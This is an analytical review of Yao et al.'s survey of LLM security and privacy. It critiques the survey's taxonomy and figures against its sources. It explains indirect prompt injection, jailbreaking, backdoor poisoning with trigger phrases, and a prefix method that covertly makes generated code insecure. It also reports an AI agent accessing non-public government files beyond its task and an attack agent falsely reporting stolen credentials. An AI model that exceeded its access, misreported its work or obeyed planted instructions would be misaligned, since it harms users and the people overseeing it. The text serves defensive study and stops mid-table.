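# Yao et al.'s survey of large language model security and privacy: its taxonomy, findings and later evidence

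## What the survey is and how it divides the literature

*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2024), subtitled *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, is a review article on how language models affect computer security. Yifan Yao wrote it with Jinhao Duan, Kaidi Xu, Yuanfang Cai, Zhibo Sun and Yue Zhang, all from Drexel University's computer science department in Philadelphia. They released a preprint in December 2023. The journal *High-Confidence Computing* received the manuscript on 30 November 2023, accepted a revised version on 28 January 2024 and published it online on 1 March 2024.

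A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when the network practises predicting missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, after which the model tends to do what a user asks instead of merely continuing the user's text. Inference is the running of the trained model to answer a request. (An "inference attack" is something else, the deducing of private facts.)

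Yao and colleagues ask three questions about large language models: how the models help security and privacy; what risks they bring when people use them maliciously, including which kinds of cyberattack they make easier; and what weaknesses the models have and how developers can defend them. Yao and colleagues write that other surveys cover one or two of these questions, and that theirs is "to the best of our knowledge" the first to cover all three.

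The survey assigns a group of papers to each question, according to whether the model is a defender's tool, an attacker's tool, or the target of an attack.

| Group | Role of the model | Papers | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Defender's tool | 83 | Code security, by stage of writing, testing and running software; data security and privacy |
| Bad | Attacker's tool | 54 | Attacks at the level of hardware, operating system, software, network or user |
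| Ugly | Target | 144 | Weaknesses of the model as a trained AI system; weaknesses in the software and services around it; defences |

The total is 281 papers, just over half of them "ugly". The label is a little misleading because the group includes work on protecting models as well as attacking them. It includes a paper on removing harmful material from training data, for example, but not one on catching phishing emails with ChatGPT, which counts as "good".

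From this collection Yao and colleagues draw six numbered findings:

- Finding I: more researchers use LLMs to strengthen security than to attack it, and the models do the security community more good than harm.
- Finding II: in code security, most of the studies that compare LLM-based methods with earlier ones (17 of 25) favour the LLMs.
- Finding III: LLMs also beat existing solutions at protecting data, with less manual work, and ChatGPT is the model that researchers use most.
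- Finding IV: user-level attacks, such as misinformation and social engineering, are the most common kind, with 33 papers.
- Finding V: research on extracting a model or its parameters is scarce and mostly theoretical.
- Finding VI: few researchers have studied how a model's architecture affects its safety, and safe instruction tuning needs more work.

### Papers that belong in two groups

The division looks clean until one follows particular papers through it. Some turn up twice.

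One of them concerns software libraries. Developers build applications on code that other people maintain, and a flaw in a library can expose every application that calls it to what is known as a supply-chain attack. Scanning tools warn developers about vulnerable libraries, but many developers distrust the warnings until somebody demonstrates the damage in their own program. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Can ChatGPT Support Human Security Testers*, had ChatGPT write these demonstrations. They gave it a description of the known flaw, the application's code and a test from the library's developers that exposes the flaw, and asked for a matching test of the application.

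Yao and colleagues cite the work under its first title, *How well does LLM generate security tests?* (2023), and report its result as 24 successful attacks across 55 applications. They discuss it on the good side, under the generation of test cases, and cite it again on the bad side, among examples of people using LLMs to attack software.

"Attacks" is a strong word for these tests, which the researchers ran on their own copies of open-source programs to see whether the flaw would make a program throw an error or freeze. In a later revision of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report 24 demonstrations of vulnerability for 49 applications, a success rate of 49% rather than the 44% that the survey's figures give. On the same applications, one older test generator produced four demonstrations and another produced none. ChatGPT also produced none when the researchers withheld the library's own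 test. That test is often in a public code repository, where an attacker can find it as easily as a defender. The survey therefore has some justification for also filing the study under attacks, even though the study's purpose was defensive.

The other case is a study of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to lure people into clicking a link or giving up information. In the first of two experiments in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent emails to 112 people recruited around a university, about 28 in each of four groups. An existing, generic phishing email got 19–28% of its recipients to click, and an email from GPT-4 got 30–44%. One the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting people's habits and biases, got 69–79%, and one made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad got 43–81%. Yao and colleagues put this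 experiment under network-level attacks.

In the second experiment, Heiding and colleagues asked four language models to judge 20 emails, four of each type. Claude, the best of the models, recognised the malicious intent of only one of the four GPT-4 emails (25%) when asked what the email was for, but it caught all four when asked how suspicious the email was. Heiding and colleagues call these numbers an indication. The survey places this half of the study under data reliability, in its "good" category.

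Heiding and colleagues wrote that the models sometimes surpassed human detection but were "often" slightly less accurate than people. The survey changes "often" to "occasionally", which makes the models look better at detection than they were.

The study was published in *IEEE Access* on 11 March 2024, ten days after the survey went online, as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024). Its results on writing phishing emails have since dated faster than the survey's classification of the study. In a later experiment with 101 participants, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), fully automated AI emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. The participants and emails differed from those of 2023, so the two sets of rates don't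 form a strict trend. Still, GPT-4 working alone did much worse than the hand-written emails in the first study, and the second found no such gap.

The division is by purpose rather than technique, and one technique can serve either purpose. Penetration testing is an especially clear example, because a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. In the preprint of the survey, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) place PentestGPT, an LLM-based tool for this work, among the good papers. A similar system from Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito lets an LLM probe a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine. It is among the bad papers, under attacks on operating systems, although nothing in the two techniques accounts for the difference.

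The survey also applies its division between "bad" and "ugly" inconsistently. Robin Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs can infer a person's location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit posts. Yao and colleagues list this work once as social engineering (bad) and once as an attack on the models (ugly). Only the first fits the survey's own definition, because the attacker uses the model as a tool against the person who wrote the posts.

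The counts for the three groups add up to exactly 281, with no allowance for overlap. Either Yao and colleagues counted a paper like Heiding's in only one group, or they counted it twice and there are fewer than 281 distinct papers. They don't explain which they did. A few double entries would barely change the ratio of 83 to 54, but a reader can't tell how many there are.

### How the authors collected the papers

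Yao and colleagues describe their method very briefly, saying that they searched Google Scholar and compiled papers on security and privacy involving LLMs. They give no search terms or selection criteria, so another researcher could not repeat the search or estimate what it missed. They also don't grade the quality of the papers they found.

In the published version of the survey, 82 of the papers date from between 2007 and 2022. The oldest model in its table of popular LLMs is Google's BERT, from 2018, so the earliest of these papers can't be about any model in that table. They are presumably background on older kinds of attack, which is reasonable to cite but odd to count as LLM security research.

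The survey also does not separate strong evidence from weak. In the introduction, Yao and colleagues cite "a research study" in which GPT-3 found 213 vulnerabilities in a code repository, while a leading commercial tool found 99. The reference list shows that the source is a web article by Chris Koch, titled in the first person. The table of code-security work also includes a blog post from the security company Apiiro in its own row, next to papers from peer-reviewed conferences. Much of the news in this field appeared in blog posts in late 2023, and a survey that ignored them would have missed some of it. But where a conclusion rests on the number of papers that support it, a blog post counts as much as a controlled experiment.

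Yao and colleagues also make an arithmetical error. They write that the monthly number of papers peaked at 38 in October 2023, "accounting for 15.97% of all the collected papers", but 38 out of 281 is 13.5%. The stated percentage would require a total of 238 papers.

The preprint may explain that number. In it, Yao and colleagues count 43 papers from 2021 and 2022, which leaves 238 of the 281 from 2023. The percentage may be October's share of those 238 papers, wrongly described, or it may be left over from a draft that covered fewer papers. Neither explanation makes the published sentence correct, because the journal version raised the number of earlier papers from 43 to 82 and kept the percentage. With 82 earlier papers, October's share of the 2023 papers would be 19.1%.

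The totals are also inconsistent. One version of the preprint gives 279 papers in its introduction, but its group counts of 83, 54 and 143 add up to 280. No finding depends on these discrepancies, but they suggest that nobody recomputed the numbers as the collection grew, which is a reason to treat the survey's other tallies as approximate.

### How later surveys use the division

By 2025 much of the field had moved from models that answer questions to agents, which are systems where an LLM plans, calls software tools, acts on its surroundings and adjusts to what happens. Two surveys of agent security cover many of the same topics as Yao et al.'s survey.

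In a comparison of previous reviews, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (*LLM agents security duality*, June 2026) credit Yao and colleagues' survey with covering attacks on models, defences of models, and the use of models in both offence and defence. They criticise it for treating LLMs mainly as advanced tools and not as autonomous agents. This is a fair description of the survey's categories, but the survey also included some work on systems that are agents by most definitions, without giving it a separate category. Happe and Cito's system, for example, passed the model's proposals to a virtual machine and executed them automatically.

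Xu and colleagues are also more open about their method. They list seven databases, some of their keywords, their main period (2022 to 2025), and their reasons for excluding papers. But one of their criteria admits "influential preprints", and they don't say how they judged influence.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2025, sorts the literature into applications, threats and defences. A later revision, which includes work from 2026, covers 274 papers. The three categories resemble Yao and colleagues' "good", "bad" and "ugly", but this does not prove influence, since the survey's table of eight other surveys omits theirs. The newer survey groups defensive and offensive uses of agents under applications, and gives separate headings to attacks on agents and protection for agents, which Yao and colleagues keep together as "ugly".

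This arrangement handles ambiguous cases better because Shahriar and colleagues can classify a penetration-testing tool without first deciding whether it is good or bad. They place PentestGPT under offensive testing and separately examine whether criminals could misuse the offensive systems they collected. Xu and colleagues do not have to make that decision either, because they treat offence and defence with agents as a single subject.

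Shahriar and colleagues also give a rough measure of how well a taxonomy designed for plain models applies to agents. About half of the attacks they collected are specific to agents. About two in five either work in the same form on the underlying model or become stronger once the model has tools and memory.

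## Language models as tools for defenders and attackers

### Writing and testing code

Yao and colleagues arrange the papers on code security by the stages of a program's life cycle: writing the code, generating test inputs and, once the program is running, looking for flaws, checking for malware and making repairs. By late 2023 researchers had tried language models at all of these stages, with uneven results.

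Models used to write programs often produce insecure code. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) gave security-sensitive programming tasks to CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and 59.1% of its programs were secure. Their remedy, SVEN, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a short trained sequence of numbers, called a prefix, that is only about 0.1% of their size. The model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on an internal state that the model computes from everything before it. This state normally starts out empty. SVEN fills it with the prefix, which shifts all the later probabilities towards secure code.

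He and Vechev trained the prefix on about 1,600 programs from GitHub, taken from before and after security fixes. On lines that a fix had changed, the training favoured the secure version. On all other lines, it penalised departures from the original model so that the code would still work. With the prefix, 92.3% of CodeGen's programs were secure.

The same method can also make generated code less secure. A prefix trained to favour insecure code lowered the share of secure programs to 36.8%. The programs worked about as well as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. Yao and colleagues count the paper as "good" and report the rise to 92.3% but not the fall.

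The results on testing are stronger, especially for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash or misbehave. Compiler fuzzers are laborious to build because every input has to be a plausible program. Csmith, a well-known fuzzer for C and C++ compilers, has more than 80,000 lines of code and covers few of the languages' newer features. *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2023) uses two language models instead of hand-written rules. GPT-4 condenses the target's documentation into several candidate prompts, and the system keeps the one that performs best in a short trial run. StarCoder, a smaller and cheaper model, then writes test programs from that prompt, with earlier test programs added as examples to keep the new ones varied.

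Xia and colleagues tried Fuzz4All on nine systems that take inputs in six languages. On average, its tests ran 36.8% more code in the target systems than those of the best earlier fuzzers. It also found 98 bugs, 64 of which developers have confirmed as previously unknown. The confirmed bugs are better evidence that it works, because a fuzzer can run a lot of code without finding bugs.

Fuzzing suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. A useless test program wastes a moment of computing time, and a crash reveals a fault without anyone having to trust the model. By contrast, when a model flags a flaw after reading code, a person has to check whether the flaw exists.

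### Detecting flaws

Yao and colleagues report that only 4 of the 213 flaws GPT-3 reported in Chris Koch's experiment were false. But Koch (2023), in *Experimenting with GPT-3 for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities in Code*, writes that he checked a random sample of 60 reports and found 4 false ones. At that rate, about 14 of the 213 would be false, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 35. Koch also writes that GPT-3 and the other tool he tested both missed many flaws, which the survey leaves out.

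Koch's 129 files were examples of insecure code from a public collection, so a warning about any of them had a fair chance of being right. That made a low rate of false alarms easier to achieve than on ordinary software, where even 14 in 213 would be very good. The comparison with Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, also favored GPT-3, because Snyk Code could read only about 103 of the files.

Koch may also have judged GPT-3's findings too generously. PVS-Studio's *GPT-3 detected 213 Security Vulnerabilities... Or it did not* (2023) points to false alarms among the examples Koch chose to highlight, including a warning about uninitialised variables on lines that do initialise them. In the same example, GPT-3 missed two memory-handling errors. PVS-Studio has a commercial interest because it sells a rival code analyser, but the code is short enough for any programmer to check.

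In *Can Large Language Models Find and Fix Vulnerable Software?*, Noever (2023) ran GPT-4 on Koch's files. GPT-4 reported 393 flaws, while Snyk reported 98. Yao and colleagues summarise this as "4X faster" in their table of code-security papers, but Noever measured the number of reports, not speed. Noever infers that GPT-4 raised few false alarms because it proposed about as many fixes as it reported flaws. This is weak evidence, because a model can just as easily propose a fix for a flaw that doesn't exist.

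Noever also had GPT-4 rewrite the files, and Snyk's count of flaws then fell from 98 to 10. That is more impressive, but if GPT-4's count of 393 is about right, as he supposes, then Snyk misses three quarters of the flaws, and its count is a poor measure of whether the new code is safe. Yao and colleagues cite Koch's article as reaching a similar conclusion, but the two experiments used the same files and scanner, so they are hardly independent.

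In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Model for Vulnerability Detection*, Cheshkov, Zadorozhny and Levichev (2023) gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a harder test. They asked the models whether each of 308 Java functions was vulnerable. Half of the functions had a known flaw, and the other half were the same functions after repair. GPT-3 caught 99% of the flawed functions, but it answered yes to almost everything, and half of its warnings were false. ChatGPT caught 80%, with 49% of its warnings false. On a scale where 1 is perfect, both models scored 0.51, and a classifier that answered at random scored 0.50.

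The results "four times as many flaws" and "no better than a dummy" are compatible. A model that reports flaws everywhere will score well on a collection of insecure code, and its false alarms will show up only if the test includes repaired code. GPT-4 may well have been better than the models that Cheshkov and colleagues tested, but Noever's files can't show by how much. Cheshkov and colleagues also didn't ask their models to reason step by step, which might have helped.

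False alarms still influence how these tools are designed. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an LLM-based scanner that starts by working out what each part of a program is for and how much untrusted input reaches it. For example, a program meant to run its user's commands is not insecure just because it runs them.

### Finding II and vote counting

According to Finding II, 17 of 25 comparisons favour LLM-based methods over the state of the art and only four do not, which leaves four unexplained. The table that Yao and colleagues cite for it gives different totals. It has 30 rows, and grouping them by the stage at which the survey discusses each paper gives this count:

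| Stage | Papers | Favourable | Unfavourable | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Generating tests | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Detecting flaws | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Detecting malware | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 19 | 4 | 7 |

The language models win 19 of 23 comparisons, or 83%, so the table is kinder to them than the finding, which has them winning 68%. Several of the favourable marks, however, do not stand for a win over an older method:

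- Fu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on more than 190,000 functions. The table entry is "Higher accuracy", but in the text Yao and colleagues write that ChatGPT trailed other language models that specialise in detecting flaws.
- Two repair papers have the notes "CI Pipeline" and "Zero-shot". These describe how the researchers used the model, not how well it did.
- Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 programmers, and those with an AI assistant made critical security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. This is reassuring, but it is not an improvement.
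- He and Vechev compared SVEN with the same language model without SVEN, so their result can't show that language models beat older tools.

Correcting the marks would not fix the survey's method, which is vote counting. It judges a question by how many papers fall on each side, without weighing their quality or the size of their effects. Noever's paper and the one by Cheshkov's team count as one vote each and cancel out, although differences in their set-ups explain most of the disagreement. Fuzz4All, with 64 confirmed bugs, counts the same as the note "Zero-shot". Researchers who build a new tool are also more likely to publish when it beats the old one, so one would expect a majority of favourable papers even in a field with modest progress.

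The quality of the papers is a concern. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all 72 peer-reviewed papers centred on LLMs and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine methodological pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

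The most common of these pitfalls, which affected 73.6% of the papers throughout, was failing to identify the exact version of the model. This makes a result hard to reproduce but does not make it wrong. The choice of version can still change results considerably. When Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hate speech with three versions of GPT-4, accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%. Data leakage is more serious, because a model trained on the test examples may have memorized the answers. Evertz and colleagues found definite or likely leakage in 65.2% of the papers. In their own trial on detecting flaws, leaking a fifth of the test data into training raised a standard accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.1.

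Papers on repair had the most pitfalls, with an average of 27.8% of the nine, followed by papers on detecting flaws (23.7%). Papers on fuzzing had the fewest (15.3%). Repair is also the stage at which all five of the survey's papers have a favourable mark. The 72 papers are a different sample from the survey's, but they all passed review at leading conferences, whereas Yao and colleagues also included blog posts and technical reports. On this evidence, Finding II is well supported for fuzzing, but whether it held for detecting flaws was still an open question in 2023, and the tally does not show this.

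### Protecting data

Yao and colleagues sort the work on data security by four properties. Integrity means that data stays uncorrupted, and researchers have used LLMs to plan against ransomware or to spot anomalies in system logs. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data. In one approach, a model replaces names, addresses and card numbers with harmless substitutes. Reliability means accuracy, and traceability means being able to track where data came from and what happened to it, as a forensic investigator does.

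Some papers fit these headings poorly. Ransomware mainly makes data unavailable to its owner, but availability is not one of the four properties. Phishing detection comes under reliability, although a phishing email is a threat because it deceives people, not because it is a faulty record.

Finding III is that language models surpass current solutions at data protection and require less manual work. Of the 17 rows in the relevant table, 13 are favourable, none are unfavourable and 4 have no verdict. Such one-sided results should raise suspicion, and the notes beside the marks justify it. One favourable row is marked "Aligned w/ SOTA", which means only level with the state of the art. Others are marked "High precision" or "Effective", which are not comparisons. HuntGPT, an intrusion detection system, is marked "More effective", but the result Yao and colleagues describe in the text is that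 users understood its output better. Three rows concern watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or code as a model's output, and older data-protection tools were not built for that job. The claim about manual work has somewhat better support because it appears directly in three rows on anomaly detection.

The other half of Finding III, that researchers use ChatGPT most, is correct, since 30 of the 47 rows in the two tables list it. Even these labels are imprecise, as the tables list Fuzz4All under ChatGPT although it ran on GPT-4 and StarCoder. Yao and colleagues treat ChatGPT's popularity as a sign that it is especially effective, but it may only show that ChatGPT was the easiest model to access in 2023.

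### Attacks at five levels

For the offensive uses, Yao and colleagues ask which part of a system the attack reaches:

- Hardware: a model helps to analyse side channels, which are unintended signals from a device that can give away secrets such as encryption keys.
- Operating system: a model studies information about a computer and suggests ways to take control of it.
- Software: mostly the writing of malware. In one study, between 4% and 55% of antivirus engines detected the variants that a model had written.
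- Network: mostly phishing. One researcher used ChatGPT to generate messages aimed at more than 600 British Members of Parliament.
- User: misinformation, social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away), scientific misconduct and fraud.

Finding IV is that user-level attacks are the most common, with 33 papers (the survey's introduction gives 32). The discussion of these attacks cites exactly 33 works, presumably the ones counted. Eleven of them are defensive, cited as ways to detect or counter misinformation and machine-written text. Another 14 raise concerns about scientific misconduct, such as academics passing off a model's writing as their own. Only the remaining eight deal with deception or fraud that a security team would recognise as an attack. However, phishing is social engineering by most definitions, and moving it from the network level to the user level would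 raise the user-level count. The lead of user-level attacks therefore depends heavily on how the papers are classified.

Yao and colleagues say user-level attacks are the most common because language models can reason and converse like humans but lack access to the low-level functions of hardware and operating systems. They add that the threat could escalate if models gained such access.

Happe and Cito (2023), one of the survey's own sources, had already given a language model this access. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, they let GPT-3.5 run commands as a low-privilege user on their vulnerable virtual machine, and it routinely gained full control. The target was easy, and the model was poor at plans of several steps. Still, the experiment showed that language models need not lack such access, since anyone could add it with a little software.

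By 2025 attackers were using language models to attack real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, stealing credentials and sorting the stolen data. The AI also sometimes gave false reports, listing credentials that did not exist or presenting public information as secret.

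Most of this account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can do little to check the percentages. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy research institute IAPS, describes the incident as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. The actual impact is unknown, according to the memo.

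In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government system, apparently without anyone intending an attack. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said this happened during a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, almost three months after the agent accessed the files on 18 June (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

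Two incidents are too few to show which kind of attack is most common, and deceiving people may still be the main criminal use of language models. But they do overturn the reason Yao and colleagues gave for expecting few attacks at the lower levels. The Medicare case also doesn't fit neatly into the survey's three groups, because the "bad" group assumes an attacker who uses the model as a tool, and this case seems to have had no such attacker.

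### Finding I: more good than harm

Finding I draws a conclusion about the real-world effects of language models from a count of papers, 83 on defensive uses and 54 on offensive ones. If anything, the count understates the lead of defence, because it includes 11 papers on detection and countermeasures among the user-level attacks. Counting those as defensive would change the totals to 94 and 43.

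The verdict assumes that the number of papers on each side reflects the benefit or damage done, but Yao and colleagues give no argument for this. Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely publish their methods. Published attacks often serve to warn defenders, and a published defence may never be used outside the laboratory. A technique like SVEN can also serve either side, whichever group the survey puts it in. The comparison also omits the 144 papers on the weaknesses and protection of the models themselves. A company that installs a vulnerable model takes on its weaknesses along with its benefits, so any account of good and harm should include those weaknesses.

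Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It says the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it valuable to defenders, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the model, but its argument is at least about effects. The argument would hold if defenders could use the same abilities as quickly as attackers can.

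## Attacks on the models themselves

In the survey's largest group, the 144 "ugly" papers, the language model is the target. Yao and colleagues sort the attacks into eight classes. Five are AI-inherent, meaning they exploit weaknesses that come from the model being a trained AI system. The other three, called non-AI-inherent, exploit the software, services or components around the model.

| Class | AI-inherent? | Definition | What the attacker gains |
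|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Yes | Data poisoning: corrupting the training data. Backdoors: planting a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour | A model that misbehaves, in general or only when the trigger appears |
| Inference attacks | Yes | Attribute inference: deducing personal facts from a model's responses. Membership inference: working out whether a record was in the training data | Private facts about people or about the training data |
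| Extraction attacks | Yes | Recovering training data, parameters or a working copy of a model by querying it | The data, or the model itself |
| Exploitation of bias | Yes | Taking advantage of a model's prejudiced or discriminatory output | Not stated |
| Instruction tuning attacks | Yes | Jailbreaking and prompt injection (discussed below). Denial of service: sending requests that use up computing power | Forbidden answers, control over the model's behaviour, or a slow or unavailable service |
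| Remote code execution | No | Running one's own code on the server behind an LLM application | Control of the server |
| Side channels | No | Exploiting leaks from parts of the system around the model, such as data filters | Private data, including other users' queries |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | Exploiting third-party datasets, pre-trained models or plugins | Chat histories, personal data, or the ability to run code on a user's machine |

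Some of the survey's labels are misleading. "Adversarial attack" usually includes manipulated inputs to a trained model, but Yao and colleagues discuss only poisoning and backdoors under that name. Their section on bias describes biased models but no attackers. They use "instruction tuning attacks" for attacks on models already in use, and put the poisoning of instruction-tuning data under adversarial attacks, even though it is an attack on instruction tuning. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, avoid this last problem by sorting attacks by the phase in which they happen, with poisoning under training, and jailbreaking and prompt injection under inference.

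### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Yao and colleagues define jailbreaking as bypassing a model's security features to get answers to restricted or unsafe questions, and prompt injection as crafting inputs that bypass the model's safeguards or trigger undesirable outputs. By these definitions, every jailbreak is also a prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easier to tell apart by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, a user works against the developer's rules, for instance by getting a chatbot to explain something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in the model's input that work against the user or the operator, the company that runs the application.

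The attacker need not have any access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository, and a model reads them while doing a job for someone else. The victim may only have asked for a summary of the page. The team demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat responded even to instructions that were invisible to a person viewing the page. An attacker could use the method to steal the user's data, recommend scam sites or falsify summaries, and an infected email assistant could pass the instructions on to other people's assistants. Yao and colleagues write only that Greshake's team "expressed concerns" about models that call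 on external resources, which understates what the team demonstrated.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. A planted text may contain a jailbreak, and a user can carry out a prompt injection without a third party by tricking an application into revealing its operator's hidden instructions. But the two attacks need different defenses. A model that reliably refuses to help build a weapon may still forward a private email because a web page contains an instruction to do so. Forwarding an email is an ordinary request, and the only problem here is that it didn't come from the user.

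SQL injection, an older attack, helps to explain why models follow such text. An attacker types something into a web form that a database then runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate so that the database can never interpret it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token.

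Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has no internal mechanism that marks the recruiter's sentence as a command and the candidate's as material to assess. Training can make the model favour the recruiter's sentence but can't guarantee that it will. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged person tricks into using them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they may never be able to prevent prompt injection fully.

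Xu and colleagues call the failure to separate commands from content "instruction boundary collapse" and treat it as the root cause of both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking. They suggest that the problem may be permanent, but they cite David C's article for this, so theirs is not an independent judgement. Their explanation fits jailbreaking less well, because a jailbreaker is a user and models are supposed to follow users' instructions. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still need a way to determine which of the user's instructions to refuse.

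### Where the weakness lies

Yao and colleagues classify prompt injection inconsistently. Their introduction gives it as an example of a non-AI-inherent vulnerability, but their detailed discussion treats it as AI-inherent. Both classifications have some merit, because the cause lies in the model but the damage depends on the software around it. For example, a model that can only reply to its user can mislead them, but if it can also send emails, it can leak their files.

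The survey's main evidence on remote code execution comes from Tong Liu and colleagues, who found 13 vulnerabilities in six software frameworks, including 12 that allowed remote code execution. They also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. Yao and colleagues report that the attacks were carried out through prompt injection, so an attack from an "AI-inherent" class enabled one from a "non-AI-inherent" class. A model more resistant to prompt injection would have made these attacks harder, as would an application that gave the model's output less control over the server.

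Other classes overlap too. A poisoned dataset from an outside supplier is both an adversarial attack and a supply chain vulnerability. A side channel can reveal whether a record was in the training data, which is also the aim of membership inference. The label matters because Yao and colleagues do not discuss defences against non-inherent vulnerabilities, which they consider too specific to individual cases.

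Robin Staab and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, which the survey lists both as misuse and as a weakness of the model, raises a different difficulty. Yao and colleagues describe inference attacks as ways to learn sensitive information about a model or its training data, but here the model drew personal facts from the posts themselves, without leaking training data. Language models are meant to draw conclusions from text. Developers can try to stop a model from reciting memorised records by removing them from its training data, but that would do little to stop it from working out where someone lives from posts it has just read.

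Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to all lists by type of attack because they don't show designers where to put defences. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside packages and services, and governance. Attacks with the same label can strike different layers. For example, a list by type may use "adversarial inputs" for both a string of characters mathematically optimised to disrupt the model and a planted document that the agent stores and consults weeks later. The first calls for a fix in the model, and the second for a fix in how the agent manages its memory.

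Chu supports this with two real incidents that both fall under "insecure plugin design" in a widely used list of LLM risks from the security organisation OWASP. In one, a connector for the Postmark email service leaked emails. In the other, a flaw in GitHub Copilot let a project file cause code to run. Checking where a component comes from would address the leak, but addressing the Copilot flaw means isolating the output of the agent's tools.

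In the formal version of the argument, a defence that reads data from only one layer does not change the chance of detecting an attack whose harmful content stays entirely in another. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the layers share no data, but real attacks often break that assumption. For example, a poisoned document from an agent's memory eventually becomes tokens in the model's prompt, where a prompt filter could catch it. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks frequently cross layers. This objection weakens the formal result more than it weakens the practical advice to check what data each defence can read.

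A list by type is still the better introduction. Readers learn from it what attackers do and what they gain, and it applies to plain chatbots as well as agents. It also provides terms that any other scheme needs. Chu's own table describes the threats to each layer with names such as jailbreaking, memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Yao and colleagues report that 100 poisoned examples are enough to make a model give consistently negative results or flawed outputs across various tasks, and that larger models are more susceptible. Both claims come from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. The survey's summary leaves out the trigger, a chosen phrase such as "James Bond". The poisoned models went wrong when this phrase appeared in the input, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs was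 unaffected. This is a backdoor by the survey's own definitions, although Yao and colleagues classify it as data poisoning. Xu and Parhi's classification fits this attack better because they treat backdoors as a special type of poisoning.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the training data. They then inserted the trigger phrase into negative texts from 13 tasks the models had not trained on, and counted how often the models called the texts positive. In the most successful runs, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabeled nearly all of these texts. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabeled texts more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model.

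*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker always needed 2%, poisoning the pretraining of a large model would mean planting billions of words. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, pretrained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. The documents were meant to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

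| | Wan and colleagues | Souly and colleagues (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|
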